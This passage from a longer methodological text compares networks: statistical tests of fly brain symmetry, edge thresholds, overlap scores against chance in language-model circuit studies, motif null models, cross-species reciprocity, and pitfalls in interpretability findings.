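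Training one base model and repeating only the fine-tuning from several seeds takes less compute than training several models from scratch. But all the copies share the base model's peculiarities, so the spread among them underestimates how much independently trained models would differ.

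## How the choice of nodes, edges and thresholds changes the answer

Before researchers can say whether two networks are the same, they have to choose which nodes and edges to count and which property of the graph has to match. In the same data, the two halves of the fly larva's brain are different under one reasonable definition of "the same" and alike under another. More animals, seeds and prompts reduce the uncertainty in a comparison, but they don't remove the need for these choices.

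### Three definitions of a symmetrical brain

When Pedigo and colleagues compared the two halves of the larva's brain, they wrote each definition of symmetry as a null hypothesis, a precise claim of no difference that the data could contradict. They first chose to count only connections that stay on one side, draw an edge wherever one neuron made at least one synapse onto another, and treat synapses onto axons and dendrites alike. They also did not pair individual neurons across the two sides.

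The density test assumes that every possible connection exists independently and with the same probability. Its null hypothesis is that this probability is equal on the left and right sides, $p_L = p_R$. The test rejected this hypothesis even though the densities differed only slightly, at 0.016 on the left and 0.017 on the right.

Few neuroscientists would call a brain asymmetrical just because one side has 7% fewer connections, but density affects almost every other measurement of a graph. If connections formed at random, that side would also have about 20% fewer closed loops of three neurons, since $0.93^3 \approx 0.80$.

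The group connection test allows for different kinds of neuron. Pedigo and colleagues sorted the neurons into 18 broad groups, such as sensory neurons and Kenyon cells, and estimated $B_{kl}$, the probability that a neuron in group $k$ connects to one in group $l$. The null hypothesis is that these probabilities are the same on both sides, $B_L = B_R$. They tested 285 pairs of groups, leaving out those with no connections on one or both sides. Even if no probabilities differed, about 14 tests would give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so they used a stricter threshold. Seven pairs still differed, all with a higher connection probability on the right.

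That pattern would be expected if the left side followed the same plan as the right at a lower density. The density-adjusted test takes this as its null hypothesis, $B_L = cB_R$, where $c$ is 0.93, the ratio of the two densities. Under this definition, the only differences were the two in the outputs of Kenyon cells. Pedigo and colleagues then removed the Kenyon cells and ran all three tests again.

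| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value, all neurons | p-value, no Kenyon cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | $p_L = p_R$ | below $10^{-23}$ | below $10^{-27}$ |
| Group connection | $B_L = B_R$ | below $10^{-7}$ | below 0.01 |
| Density-adjusted | $B_L = cB_R$ | below 0.01 | about 0.60 |

At this level of description, the asymmetry consists of an overall difference in density and a difference specific to Kenyon cells. Pedigo and colleagues suggest that the Kenyon cell difference may reflect the partly random wiring of these cells. However, the evidence they cite for randomness concerns the cells' inputs, and the differences here are in their outputs.

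A p-value of 0.60 doesn't prove that the rest of the brain is symmetrical. The result may also depend on the choice of groups. Finer groups might have revealed differences that the broad ones average away, but each pair of groups would have had fewer possible connections, making any difference harder to detect.

### Dropping the weak edges

In these tests, a single synapse counted as an edge, although weak edges are the least likely to recur from one side or animal to another. Pedigo and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with rising thresholds on edge strength. They measured strength in two ways, as the number of synapses from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, $s_{ij}$, and as the share of neuron $j$'s input that came from neuron $i$, $s_{ij}/D_j$, where $D_j$ is the total number of synapses onto neuron $j$.

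With a threshold on synapse counts, the density test detected a difference between the left and right sides at every level tested, because the right side had more edges of every strength. The density-adjusted test also detected a difference until about 60% of the edges were removed. With a threshold on input share, the density-adjusted test stopped detecting a difference once the weakest 20% of edges were removed, and the density test detected none with the weakest 40% removed.

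The two sides have about the same number of strong edges when strength is measured as share of input. Removing edges makes any test less sensitive, but that can't explain this result, because about 22,000 edges per side would have been left, and a 7% gap between two counts of that size is about seven standard errors.

### Dividing by a neuron's total input

Input shares matter even more when two maps differ greatly in completeness. The nerve cord maps that Matsliah and colleagues aligned, for example, differ threefold in synapse count. Suppose a neuron receives 600 synapses in both sexes, 60 of them from one partner, and the male map captures them all while the female map captures a third. The connection then has 60 synapses in the male map and 20 in the female map, which looks like a large sex difference. Divided by the neuron's total inputs of 600 and 200, both are 10%.

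This correction works if the missing synapses are spread evenly over a neuron's partners. If the female map mostly lost the thin twigs where one partner makes its synapses, that partner's share would fall and the other partners' shares would rise.

Dividing by the total also removes real differences in the amount of input. Pedigo and colleagues cite an earlier study of growing fly larvae in which the number of synapses from one sensory cell type onto nerve cord neurons increased 3- to 10-fold, while their share of those neurons' input stayed about the same, so whether the connections changed depends on the measure. The share is probably the better guide to how much one neuron influences another, which is why Matsliah and colleagues chose it.

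A neuron's input shares add up to 100%, so a change in one input changes the shares of the others. The neuron type AN02A001 supplies a larger share of the input to vMS12, a type from the male song circuit, in females than in males. Matsliah and colleagues attribute this to females lacking the male-only neurons that also connect to vMS12. A partner that supplies 20 of 200 synapses has a share of 10%, and if 100 of the others disappear, its share doubles although its own connection is the same. AN02A001 may well have more relative influence in females, but its larger share does not show that it has grown new synapses.

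For their circuit diagrams, Matsliah and colleagues also dropped connections with fewer than 5 synapses in the male map and fewer than 3 in the female one. The lower female cutoff only partly makes up for the threefold gap in synapse counts. If the sexes were identical, a connection with 6 synapses in the male map would have about 2 in the female map, so it would be dropped only from the female diagram. They guarded against a similar problem at their later cutoffs, such as 1% of a target's input. If a connection to a shared partner passed the cutoff in one sex, they drew it in the other too, however weak it was. Otherwise, a connection that made up 1.1% of the input in one sex and 0.9% in the other would have appeared in only one sex.

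### Jaccard overlap and chance

Density and group tests compare rates, so two networks can pass all of them without having a single connection in common. If researchers know which nodes correspond, they can compare the edges themselves. *Multiscale comparative connectomics* describes the simplest way to do this, which is to treat each connectome as a "bag of edges" and test each edge separately for a difference between groups of individuals. That requires several individuals per group. With only two networks, a common alternative is Jaccard overlap. For two sets that each have $n$ members and share $X$ of them, it is

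$$J = \frac{X}{2n - X}.$$

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses this formula to calculate the score two random sets would get, which depends on the number of items available to choose from.

Suppose the five most important heads are numbers 1 to 5 in one model and 3 to 7 in another. The two sets share three of the seven heads that appear in either, so the overlap is 0.43. If each model has ten heads, two random sets of five have an average overlap of 0.35, and half of all random pairs overlap by at least 0.43. If each model has 1,000 heads, the average overlap between random sets is about 0.003, and fewer than one random pair in a million reaches 0.43.

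A score can easily beat chance when the pool is large, so researchers also need to know how high it could reasonably be. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the overlap between circuits found on different variants of the same task in the same model. For circuits made of the top 5% of edges, the average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and how the variants differed. Random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.03. An overlap of 0.4 between two models could therefore be far above chance and at least as high as the overlap between two circuits from a single model.

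### The cutoff decides the verdict

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a language model to follow instructions changes the circuit it uses when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They compared the original and instruction-trained versions of three models. Each instruction-trained version was made from the original, so their parts correspond. Before looking at the results, they decided that an overlap above 0.6 would count as high and one below 0.3 as low.

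| Edges kept | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Top 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With ten edges, all three models share eight and count as high, but with 1,000 edges, none counts as high. Pandere and colleagues chose the top 50 edges in advance, which prevented them from picking the most convenient cutoff afterwards, but 50 is still arbitrary. At that cutoff, Llama's wiring counts as preserved and the other two models fall in between.

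They have better evidence than edge overlap for their conclusion that training adjusts the existing circuit rather than replacing it. The lists of the ten most important heads overlapped by 0.67 or more in every family. Ablating the five heads that most favoured the prompt's claim also made both versions of every model less likely to follow it, while ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

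### Heads or neurons

The choice of nodes can reverse a result. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the nodes and once with individual MLP neurons. For each task, they defined a common circuit containing the nodes that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts.

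| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in a model | 234 to 1,188 | about 229,000 to 350,000 |
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the common circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

With the coarse nodes, the model appears to use the same circuit for every prompt of a task, but also much the same circuit for unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions. The neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but hardly any neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani tried sparse-autoencoder features on one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

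Coarse circuits overlap partly because they consist mostly of MLP blocks, and the model has few of these. Gemma 2 2B has 234 nodes, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, and only 26 are MLP blocks. A circuit with 10% of the nodes contains 23. In the Gemma models, over 93% of the nodes in the coarse circuits were MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain at least 21 of the same 26 blocks, they must share at least 16, whatever the tasks are.

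The extraction method mattered as well. For the same task and the same coarse nodes, circuits from two different attribution methods overlapped by 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both extracted with one of those methods, overlapped by 0.56. A researcher who used a different method on each of two models could easily mistake the difference in method for a difference between the models.

### Circuits for small logic proofs

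Two circuits for a natural-language task may differ because of the extraction or because the task mixes several skills, and it is hard to tell which. Sheng and Fu (2026) avoided this problem in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* by training transformers on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Given some facts and a goal, the model has to write the next command, called a tactic. Four of the nine tasks need a single rule, such as combining proofs of $p$ and $q$ into a proof of "$p$ and $q$". The other five combine rules, as in proving "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" with no proof of $r$. Names and irrelevant facts vary at random while the rules stay fixed, so the researchers know which steps each task requires.

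Each model had eight layers of 128 heads. Training forced three-quarters of the weights to zero in the 75%-sparse models but set no such limit on the dense ones. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from the models.

| Graph | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Core circuit | attention outputs and MLP neurons that preserve the right tactic when the other candidates are ablated |
| Extended support graph | parts chosen in the same way from a wider list, which includes those that read from the residual stream, write to it and direct attention |
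| Fixed-loss pruning graph | the smallest tested set of parts, taken from a ranked list, that keeps the model's error within a stated budget |

To compare heads, they counted how many selected connections passed through each one and took the ten heads with the highest counts. The lists for the dense and sparse models overlapped by 0.666 on average, or about eight heads in ten. But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. With enough ties, two lists will agree because both include the lowest-numbered of the tied heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the graphs or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028.

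Comparing the first result with chance would not have exposed the problem. Lists drawn at random from the heads that appeared in any top ten overlapped by only 0.199, so the first result's overlap of 0.666 looked highly significant.

The 0.028 figure is not good evidence of different mechanisms either, because Sheng and Fu identified each head by its layer and number, and equivalent heads in separately trained models can have different numbers.

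The second comparison avoids this difficulty by ignoring head numbers. It groups connections by layer, by the type of part at each end, and by whether those parts also belong to the circuits for the single-rule tasks. The ten highest-scoring groups in the dense and sparse models overlapped by 0.163. If groups are drawn with equal probability, the overlap expected by chance is 0.126, and the observed overlap is barely significant (p = 0.04). If each model's high-scoring groups are drawn more often, the overlap expected by chance rises to 0.155, and the observed overlap is not significant (p = 0.32).

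Sheng and Fu rely mainly on the higher baseline, which may be too strict. If both models give high scores to the same groups, this baseline counts that real similarity as chance. The result also doesn't extend to every sparse model. The overlap between the dense model and a 50%-sparse one was 0.326, well above the 0.186 expected by chance under the stricter baseline.

Extracting a graph twice from the same model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 on the grouped connections. Random sets of the same size scored almost as high for the sparse model, at 0.75 to 0.77, and about 0.6 for the dense model. Chance overlap is high when there are few groups to choose from. With only twelve groups, any two sets of ten share at least eight. The order of the groups was a better sign of repeatability. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking scored 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for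 shuffled rankings.

Sheng and Fu also scored individual weights by a different method, which produced no ties at the cutoff. Across all nine tasks, the dense and sparse models' top-ten lists had one head in common, about what chance would give. In 16 of 18 cases, ablating the highest-ranked weights increased the error more than ablating random ones, so the method found weights that mattered. This check also relied on head numbers, so it can't show whether the two models use equivalent heads.

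### What stayed stable

The sizes of the graphs were more consistent than their contents. Sheng and Fu gave three sets of models a final round of reinforcement learning. One set had already learned all the tasks in a planned order, another only the single-rule tasks, and the third only the combined ones. They ranked the three sets by the share of all available parts that each graph contained. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the core extraction, and when, in the other graphs, they counted a head's query and key as two nodes instead of one. These changes moved the average shares by at most 0.024.

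The ranking of the models by size depended on which graph was measured and on the error budget. The models that had learned all the tasks had the smallest core circuits, while the models that had learned only combined tasks had the smallest pruning graphs. At the tightest error budget, 0.04, the models that had learned all the tasks had the largest pruning graphs, but at 0.08 and above the single-rule models did. Only about 30% of extractions met the tightest budget, so the ranking there is less reliable. The core circuits were also not small, containing on average between 51% and 78% of the available parts.

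Sheng and Fu also looked at the parts of a combined task's core circuit that were missing from the circuits for its single-rule components. In one sparse model, ablating all these parts lowered accuracy on every combined task, in one case from 97.5% to 29.5%, but barely affected the single-rule tasks. This is stronger evidence than overlap that the parts have a specific function. The models that improved most on combined tasks also had the largest proportion of such parts, but this pattern rests on two sets of models, and of those two, the set that improved more had the smaller proportion.

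They recommend that anyone who reports a circuit should state

- which graph it is, and whether query and key are separate nodes
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold
- how parts were scored and how ties were broken
- the random baseline
- the level at which circuits were compared
- any control experiments that limit the conclusion.

Tie-breaking may look like a fussy thing to report, but in this study it made the difference between 0.666 and 0.028.

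The artificial task made these checks possible, but it also limits what they show about ordinary language models. Models trained on all the tasks averaged about 96% on proofs in the familiar format and under 1% when Sheng and Fu changed the irrelevant facts in ways the models had not seen. The circuits therefore come from models that had learned one narrow format rather than logic in general. In the core circuits, keeping only the parts for the wrong single-rule tasks still preserved over 70% of predictions, compared with about 30% for random parts, so much of each circuit probably handles the shared format. Ties may also be rarer in other studies, because Sheng and Fu scored heads by counting connections, while many methods use continuous scores.

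### When a coarse description is the right one

Sheng and Fu illustrate one proof where the dense and sparse models use different parts but follow the same path. Attention selects some earlier information and writes it into the residual stream, and later MLPs raise the score of the right tactic. This path would describe almost any transformer that uses attention to solve a task, so finding it in both models is weak evidence that they solve this one the same way, although two models can share an algorithm without sharing heads.

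Grouping parts together is justified if they are interchangeable for the question being studied. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 connect to B1 and B2 respectively in one fly, and to B2 and B1 in another. The flies have no connection in common, but the rate of connection from group A to group B is identical. If A1 and A2 carry the same signal, and B1 and B2 have the same effect, we should compare the group rates and ignore the difference in individual edges. But if A1 responds to food and A2 to poison, and B1 triggers approach and B2 retreat, the first fly would approach food and retreat from poison while the second would do the reverse, and the group rate would not show this difference.

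Kenyon cells vary in number and can't be paired one to one, so researchers have little choice but to compare populations. For AI models, they can check whether a coarse description is still informative by extracting a circuit for an unrelated task from one of the models. If that circuit overlaps with the same model's circuit for the original task as much as the two models' circuits for the original task overlap with each other, the agreement between the models is no evidence that they perform that task in the same way.

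## Small recurring patterns and what chance would produce

Researchers can also compare two networks by counting how often small patterns of connections occur in each. This doesn't require pairing their nodes, so it works for networks of different sizes and for species whose neurons have no known counterparts. But any network with enough connections contains many such patterns by accident, so a count means little until we know how many chance would produce.

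### Counting feed-forward loops

*Network motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002) defines a motif as a pattern of connections that occurs significantly more often in a real network than in randomised ones. The paper reports motifs in networks from biochemistry, neurobiology, ecology and engineering. One-way and two-way connections can link three nodes in 13 patterns. The best known is the feed-forward loop, in which X connects to Y and Z, and Y also connects to Z.

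The usual test has four steps.

1. Count how often the pattern occurs in the real network.
2. Randomise the network by picking two connections, such as A→C and D→F, and swapping their targets to give A→F and D→C. Every node keeps the same number of inputs and outputs. Repeat this many times, skipping any swap that would duplicate a connection or join a node to itself.
3. Count the pattern again in many networks randomised this way.
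4. Compute the z-score, $z = (N_{\text{real}} - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random counts.

Suppose a network has six neurons that form two feed-forward loops: A→B, A→C, B→C and D→E, D→F, E→F. The swap in step 2 would destroy both loops. Exactly 25 networks give each neuron the same number of inputs and outputs as it has here. Four of them, including the original, contain two feed-forward loops, and the other 21 contain none. The mean number of loops is therefore 8/25 = 0.32, the standard deviation is 0.73, and the original network's z-score is (2 − 0.32)/0.73 ≈ 2.3.

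If the random counts followed a bell curve, a z-score that high would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Here, 4 of the 25 networks (16%) reach it. Large networks usually have smoother distributions, but z-scores for rare patterns can mislead in the same way.

### Families of networks

Large networks tend to have large z-scores, which makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, therefore compared whole profiles of z-scores. Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation*, give the formula for the normalised score of pattern $i$:

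$$s_i = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}}.$$

If three patterns have z-scores of 3, 0 and −4 in a small network and 30, 0 and −40 in a large one, both networks have the profile 0.6, 0 and −0.8.

Milo and colleagues used these profiles to group networks into a few families. One family included neuronal wiring, protein signalling and the gene networks that control development. The gene networks of microorganisms formed another, and links between web pages had profiles similar to those of social networks. A worm's nervous system and a network of developmental genes do very different things, so networks with similar profiles don't necessarily perform similar computations.

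### Wiring by distance alone

Randomized networks that keep each neuron's number of inputs and outputs don't preserve its location. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and if A and C are both close to B, they are probably close to each other too. Triangles would therefore be common even if neurons connected to their neighbours at random. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, made this objection using a toy network in which the probability of a connection falls with distance. The usual test found the same motifs in the toy network as in the roundworm's wiring, although nothing had selected the toy network's motifs for a function.

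Milo and colleagues published a reply in the same issue of *Science*. Their earlier classification had placed geometric networks in a different family from neuronal wiring, so a distance rule may reproduce the list of over-represented patterns without reproducing the whole profile.

Counting triangles is a simple way to check this. If three one-way connections join three neurons in a triangle, their directions can combine in eight ways. Six of these are feed-forward loops and two are cycles (A→B→C→A). In the toy network, A is as far from B as B is from A, so both directions are equally likely and there should be three feed-forward loops for every cycle. *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,962,277 feed-forward loops and 280,558 cycles in the whole fly brain, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

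A symmetrical distance rule can't produce that ratio, but a general flow of signals from the senses towards the muscles would raise it, as would neurons with many more outputs than inputs. The ratio therefore doesn't show that evolution favoured feed-forward loops for their own sake.

### Reciprocal connections in rat cortex

In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits* (2005), Song, Sjöström and colleagues recorded from up to four neurons at a time in slices of rat visual cortex. They made each neuron fire in turn and checked whether the others responded. They found 931 of 8,050 possible connections, or 11.6%. If connections occurred independently at that rate, about 54 of the 4,025 pairs would be connected in both directions. They found 218, about four times as many.

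Song and colleagues checked for several possible artefacts. Connection probability didn't depend systematically on the distance between neurons, probably because the cells were so close together that their branches overlapped. It also showed no strong trend with depth in the slice, which might have appeared if cutting had removed axons. The excess remained when they included only animals 14 to 16 days old.

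An excess of reciprocal pairs can arise even if a connection from A to B doesn't make one from B to A more likely. Suppose a quarter of pairs have an independent 46% chance of connecting in each direction, and the rest never connect. The table compares this with uniform wiring.

| Type of pair | Uniform wiring | A quarter of pairs can connect | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 3,148 | 3,309 | 3,312 |
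| Connected one way | 823 | 500 | 495 |
| Connected both ways | 54 | 215 | 218 |

The quarter was chosen to match the data, so the good fit is not evidence for this particular model. But it shows that hidden groups of neurons could produce the excess without any tendency to return a connection. Song and colleagues acknowledge that extreme unevenness in connection probability could explain their result, but say that such unevenness would probably reflect real differences, perhaps between subclasses of neuron.

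They then tested patterns of three neurons against a stricter null model, which kept the observed shares of one-way and two-way pairs. Otherwise, a triangle might have seemed unusually common just because it contained a two-way pair. Several densely connected patterns were still more common than expected. If A was connected to B and B to C, in either direction, A and C were several times more likely than chance to be connected. Hidden groups of densely connected neurons would also produce this pattern, and *Dense Neuron Clustering Explains Connectivity Statistics in Cortical Microcircuits* proposes clustering as the explanation.

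Not every study of cortex finds an excess of reciprocal pairs. *Slicing, sampling, and distance-dependent effects affect network measures* cites one that found none.

### One fly brain, four null models

Lin and colleagues compared the female FlyWire brain with four kinds of random network. In the brain, reciprocity, the probability that neuron B connects back to neuron A if A connects to B, was 13.8%. The clustering coefficient, the probability that two neurons are connected if both are connected to a third, was 4.6%.

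| Null model | What the random networks keep | Reciprocity in the fly, relative to chance | Clustering in the fly, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | number of connections | 858 times | 144 times |
| Degree-preserving | each neuron's number of inputs and outputs | 43.8 times | 7.6 times |
| Distance | connection rates for near and distant pairs | 45.9 times | 10.9 times |
| Brain region | inputs and outputs, and connection rates within and between 78 regions | 7.2 times | 2.9 times |

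Both measures exceed chance under every model, so the conclusion that fly brains have many reciprocal connections is fairly secure. The size of the excess is less certain because it depends on the model, falling from 858 times to about seven. The distance model is also quite crude, because it only separates pairs by whether they are less than 50 micrometres apart and doesn't preserve each neuron's number of connections.

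About 30% of the fly's neurons belong to a rich club, a group of well-connected neurons that connect to each other more than expected. Their connections to each other outnumber what the degree-preserving model predicts, but this result, too, disappears under the strictest model, the brain-region model. The connection rates between regions are enough to explain the pattern.

Three-neuron cycles were more common in the brain as a whole than in randomised versions of it, but less common in most individual regions than in randomised versions of those regions. This is probably because randomising the whole brain scatters connections between distant regions, which makes triangles of any kind rare. Randomising one region keeps its connections within that region, so the comparison is stricter.

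None of these models keeps the connection rates between cell types, which can matter even more. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, the paper on the hemibrain map, describes a group of 25 cells, called ER4d, in which every cell connects to every other, for a total of 600 connections. Two cells in this region connect with an average probability of 0.19, so uniform wiring would produce the group with a probability of $0.19^{600}$, or about $10^{-432}$. But if the null model keeps the rate at which ER4d cells connect to each other, which is 100%, every random network contains the group, so it is not unusual under that model.

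Researchers defined many fly cell types partly by their connections, so the cell-type model, which keeps the connection rates between types, builds some of the wiring pattern into the null model. It works well for finding structure that cell types don't explain, but poorly for testing whether the wiring is random.

### Letting the data choose the null model

*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard, 2023) tried the usual test for motifs on random networks that contained no real ones. Four models generated the networks, differing in whether they preserved the number of inputs and outputs, the number of reciprocal pairs, both or neither. The test found almost no motifs when the null model was the one that had generated the network, but it could find spurious ones when a different null model was used.

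Their alternative is to look for the shortest complete description of the network. The method replaces each occurrence of a pattern with a single node, then adds up the bits needed to describe the patterns, the simplified network and how to reconstruct the original. A pattern counts as a motif only if using it shortens the total. The method also chooses among the four simpler models, so researchers don't have to pick one in advance. For a fixed null model, the probability of saving $K$ bits by chance is at most $2^{-K}$, so a saving of 10 bits has a probability below one in a thousand. This guarantee is weaker when the null model's settings come from the data, as they do here.

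Describing the fly larva's brain using patterns of three to five neurons saved 28,793 bits. The most common patterns were dense, including groups of three or five neurons in which every neuron connects to every other.

The method found no motifs in eight *C. elegans* brains, ranging from newly hatched to adult. Each neuron's number of inputs and outputs, along with the frequency of reciprocal pairs, was enough to describe the non-random structure that the method could detect. It did find motifs in more complete worm maps that included more sensory and motor neurons. In the fly larva, it found none when applied separately to the left and right antennal lobes (centres for smell), but found some when applied to both together. Whether the method finds motifs can therefore depend on which part of a nervous system researchers include.

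### Comparing species

Lin and colleagues also compiled figures for other animals. The zebrafish and mouse samples are small pieces of brain.

| Wiring diagram | Neurons | Share of possible connections that exist | Reciprocity | Relative to degree-preserving model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 127,978 | 0.016% | 0.138 | 43.8 times |
| Worm, hermaphrodite | 302 | 3.6% | 0.372 | 5.0 times |
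| Zebrafish larva, part of hindbrain | 419 | 3.2% | 0.113 | 2.6 times |
| Mouse, part of visual cortex | 111 | 5.4% | 0.088 | 1.3 times |

Lin and colleagues describe the raw reciprocities as comparable, given how much the networks differ in density, and suggest that some features of brain circuits may be conserved. But the excess over chance varies more than thirtyfold, and differences in density could explain much of that variation. Reciprocity can't exceed 1, so its maximum is about 19 times what uniform wiring would produce in the mouse sample and over 6,000 times in the fly.

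Raw reciprocity also depends on how complete the map is. If a map lacks half of all connections at random, it also lacks half of the return connections, so reciprocity falls by half. Lin and colleagues warn that differences in proofreading and thresholds affect such measures, and that statistics from a piece of brain may not represent the whole brain.

They counted only connections with at least five synapses, which left 2.6 million of the fly's 14.7 million connections. Changing this threshold had little effect on the fly's reciprocity or clustering. But they caution that using the same threshold for every species wouldn't be a fair comparison, since a given number of synapses may mean different things in different animals. In the mouse sample, a connection has 1.14 synapses on average and never more than five, so the fly's threshold would remove almost the entire network.

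### One pattern, several behaviours

A pattern that is far more common than chance would produce may still not do the same thing each time. Suppose neuron X in a feed-forward loop is active from step 1 to step 3, and a signal takes one step to cross each connection. Neuron Z then receives the direct signal from X at steps 2 to 4 and the signal through Y at steps 3 to 5.

- If Z needs both signals, it is active at steps 3 and 4, and it ignores any input from X that lasts only one step.
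- If either signal is enough, Z is active from step 2 to step 5, longer than X was.
- If Y inhibits Z, then Z is active only at step 2, so it responds briefly when X switches on.

All three cases have the same wiring, so a motif count would group them as one pattern. In the fly, the most common version has three excitatory neurons, and the next most common versions include one or two inhibitory connections. Lin and colleagues think the versions with two inhibitory connections probably release a neuron from inhibition.

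Ingram, Stumpf and Stark similarly found in 2006 that the bi-fan, in which two nodes both connect to the same two targets, had no characteristic behaviour in their models of gene networks. It could even respond in opposite ways, depending on the settings.

### Networks without cycles

A transformer's forward pass runs from the first layer to the last, so it contains no cycles. Each token the model writes is fed back as input, but in a new pass. Reciprocal connections and feedback loops are common in brains. The transformer's architecture rules them out within a forward pass, so their absence is not evidence about what the model learned.

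A null model for an AI circuit therefore has to keep the order of the layers. Suppose a circuit contains 1,000 triangles, which must all be feed-forward loops. If the null model reversed connections at random, about 250 would become cycles and 750 would stay feed-forward. Feed-forward loops would then appear a third more common than chance, even if the circuit's connections were otherwise random. The null model should probably also keep each node's type and token position, since attention in most language models can only move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

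Some graphs leave three-node motifs no room to vary. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) defines attribution graphs whose edges run only from one layer to the next. A feed-forward loop is impossible in such a graph, because it needs a connection that skips a layer. The only possible three-node patterns are a node with two targets, a node with two sources, and a chain. If node $v$ has $a_v$ inputs and $b_v$ outputs, the numbers of these patterns are

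$$\sum_v \frac{b_v(b_v-1)}{2}, \qquad \sum_v \frac{a_v(a_v-1)}{2}, \qquad \sum_v a_v b_v.$$

Rewiring that keeps the number of inputs and outputs at every node can't change any of these totals, so their standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. The smallest patterns whose counts can vary have four nodes, such as the bi-fan.

*Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (Shao, 2026) discusses the first two formulas for networks that link two kinds of node, and illustrates the danger with an interpretation from Shao's own withdrawn manuscript. In a network linking 17 tourists to 80 sites, 84.7% of the three-node patterns consisted of one tourist and two sites. That percentage is determined entirely by how many links each tourist and site had.

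In a transformer's full weight graph, nearly every possible connection exists, so almost any three components in different layers form a feed-forward loop. Motif counts become informative only after a researcher drops the weaker edges, and they then depend on the cutoff.

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin studied motifs in small trained networks in 2020. They found that training shaped the motifs, but that the choice of starting weights could strongly bias them. Researchers should therefore compare a trained network's motif counts with counts from the same network before training, as well as with counts from a randomised version of the trained network.

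### Induction heads

Interpretability researchers also look for recurring patterns, but usually identify them by their function. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If token A is followed by B, and A appears again later, the head attends to the earlier B, which helps the model predict B again.

An induction head usually relies on a previous-token head (which Trott calls a 1-back head) in an earlier layer. As a wiring pattern, this is just one component connected to a later one, which is so common that a motif count would never single it out. Induction heads are interesting because similar behaviour appears in many models, which is a fact about function rather than wiring. Finding them in two models is good evidence that the models share a computation, but it doesn't show whether the wiring behind it is similar.

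Claims about induction heads still need a comparison with chance. Xu measured how strongly each head in several models attended to the token that induction requires, relative to evenly spread attention. Xu also computed this score for randomly chosen positions to see how high it could get by chance. In three models that each use about a billion parameters per token, between 5% and 27% of heads scored above the 99th percentile of the random scores. But a few heads were enough to account for nearly all of the behaviour Xu tested. Many heads therefore attend to the right token more than chance would predict but matter little to that behaviour.

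To find the heads that matter, Xu ablated the candidates and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In every model tested, ablating three to six candidate heads did much more damage than ablating the random ones.

The absolute effects were small in Xu's test with sequences of random tokens. Even when intact, the three larger models predicted the repeated token correctly only 1% to 5% of the time. This is far better than guessing among nearly 10,000 tokens, but it leaves little accuracy for an ablation to remove.

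### Dead salmon and random networks

Matched random ablations test whether the chosen parts matter more than others in the same model, but not whether the method would also find something in a model that has learned nothing.

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity. Their analysis had tested thousands of points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so a few appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers face a similar danger, because several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

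Xu looks for specialised heads by measuring the number of independent directions in which a head's output varies across texts. A head scores about 1 if its output is always roughly the same, and higher if its output depends on the content. But in the Pythia models, first-layer heads score about 60 before any training, because their random attention is spread over every position. By the end of training, their scores have fallen to between 2 and 30.

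An untrained head can look more specialised than a trained one on this measure. Xu therefore adds up each head's score over all of training, which favours heads that gain and keep a high score over those that only start with one. Using the range of each head's scores instead would have picked out the first-layer heads, whose scores changed so much only because they started out random.

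## Comparisons across species and across model families

Two networks can share far more wiring than chance would produce simply because both inherited it. Biologists who compare species therefore try to work out when a trait arose, as well as how many species have it.

### Conserved, derived and convergent traits

A conserved trait is one that two species both kept from their common ancestor. A derived trait is one that changed in a lineage after that lineage split from its relatives. Convergent traits are similar traits that arose separately in different lineages.

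If species A and B differ, at least one of them has changed, but comparing the two doesn't show which. Biologists therefore look at an outgroup, a more distant relative whose lineage branched off earlier. If the outgroup resembles A, B probably changed, since the alternative is that the same change evolved separately in A and the outgroup.

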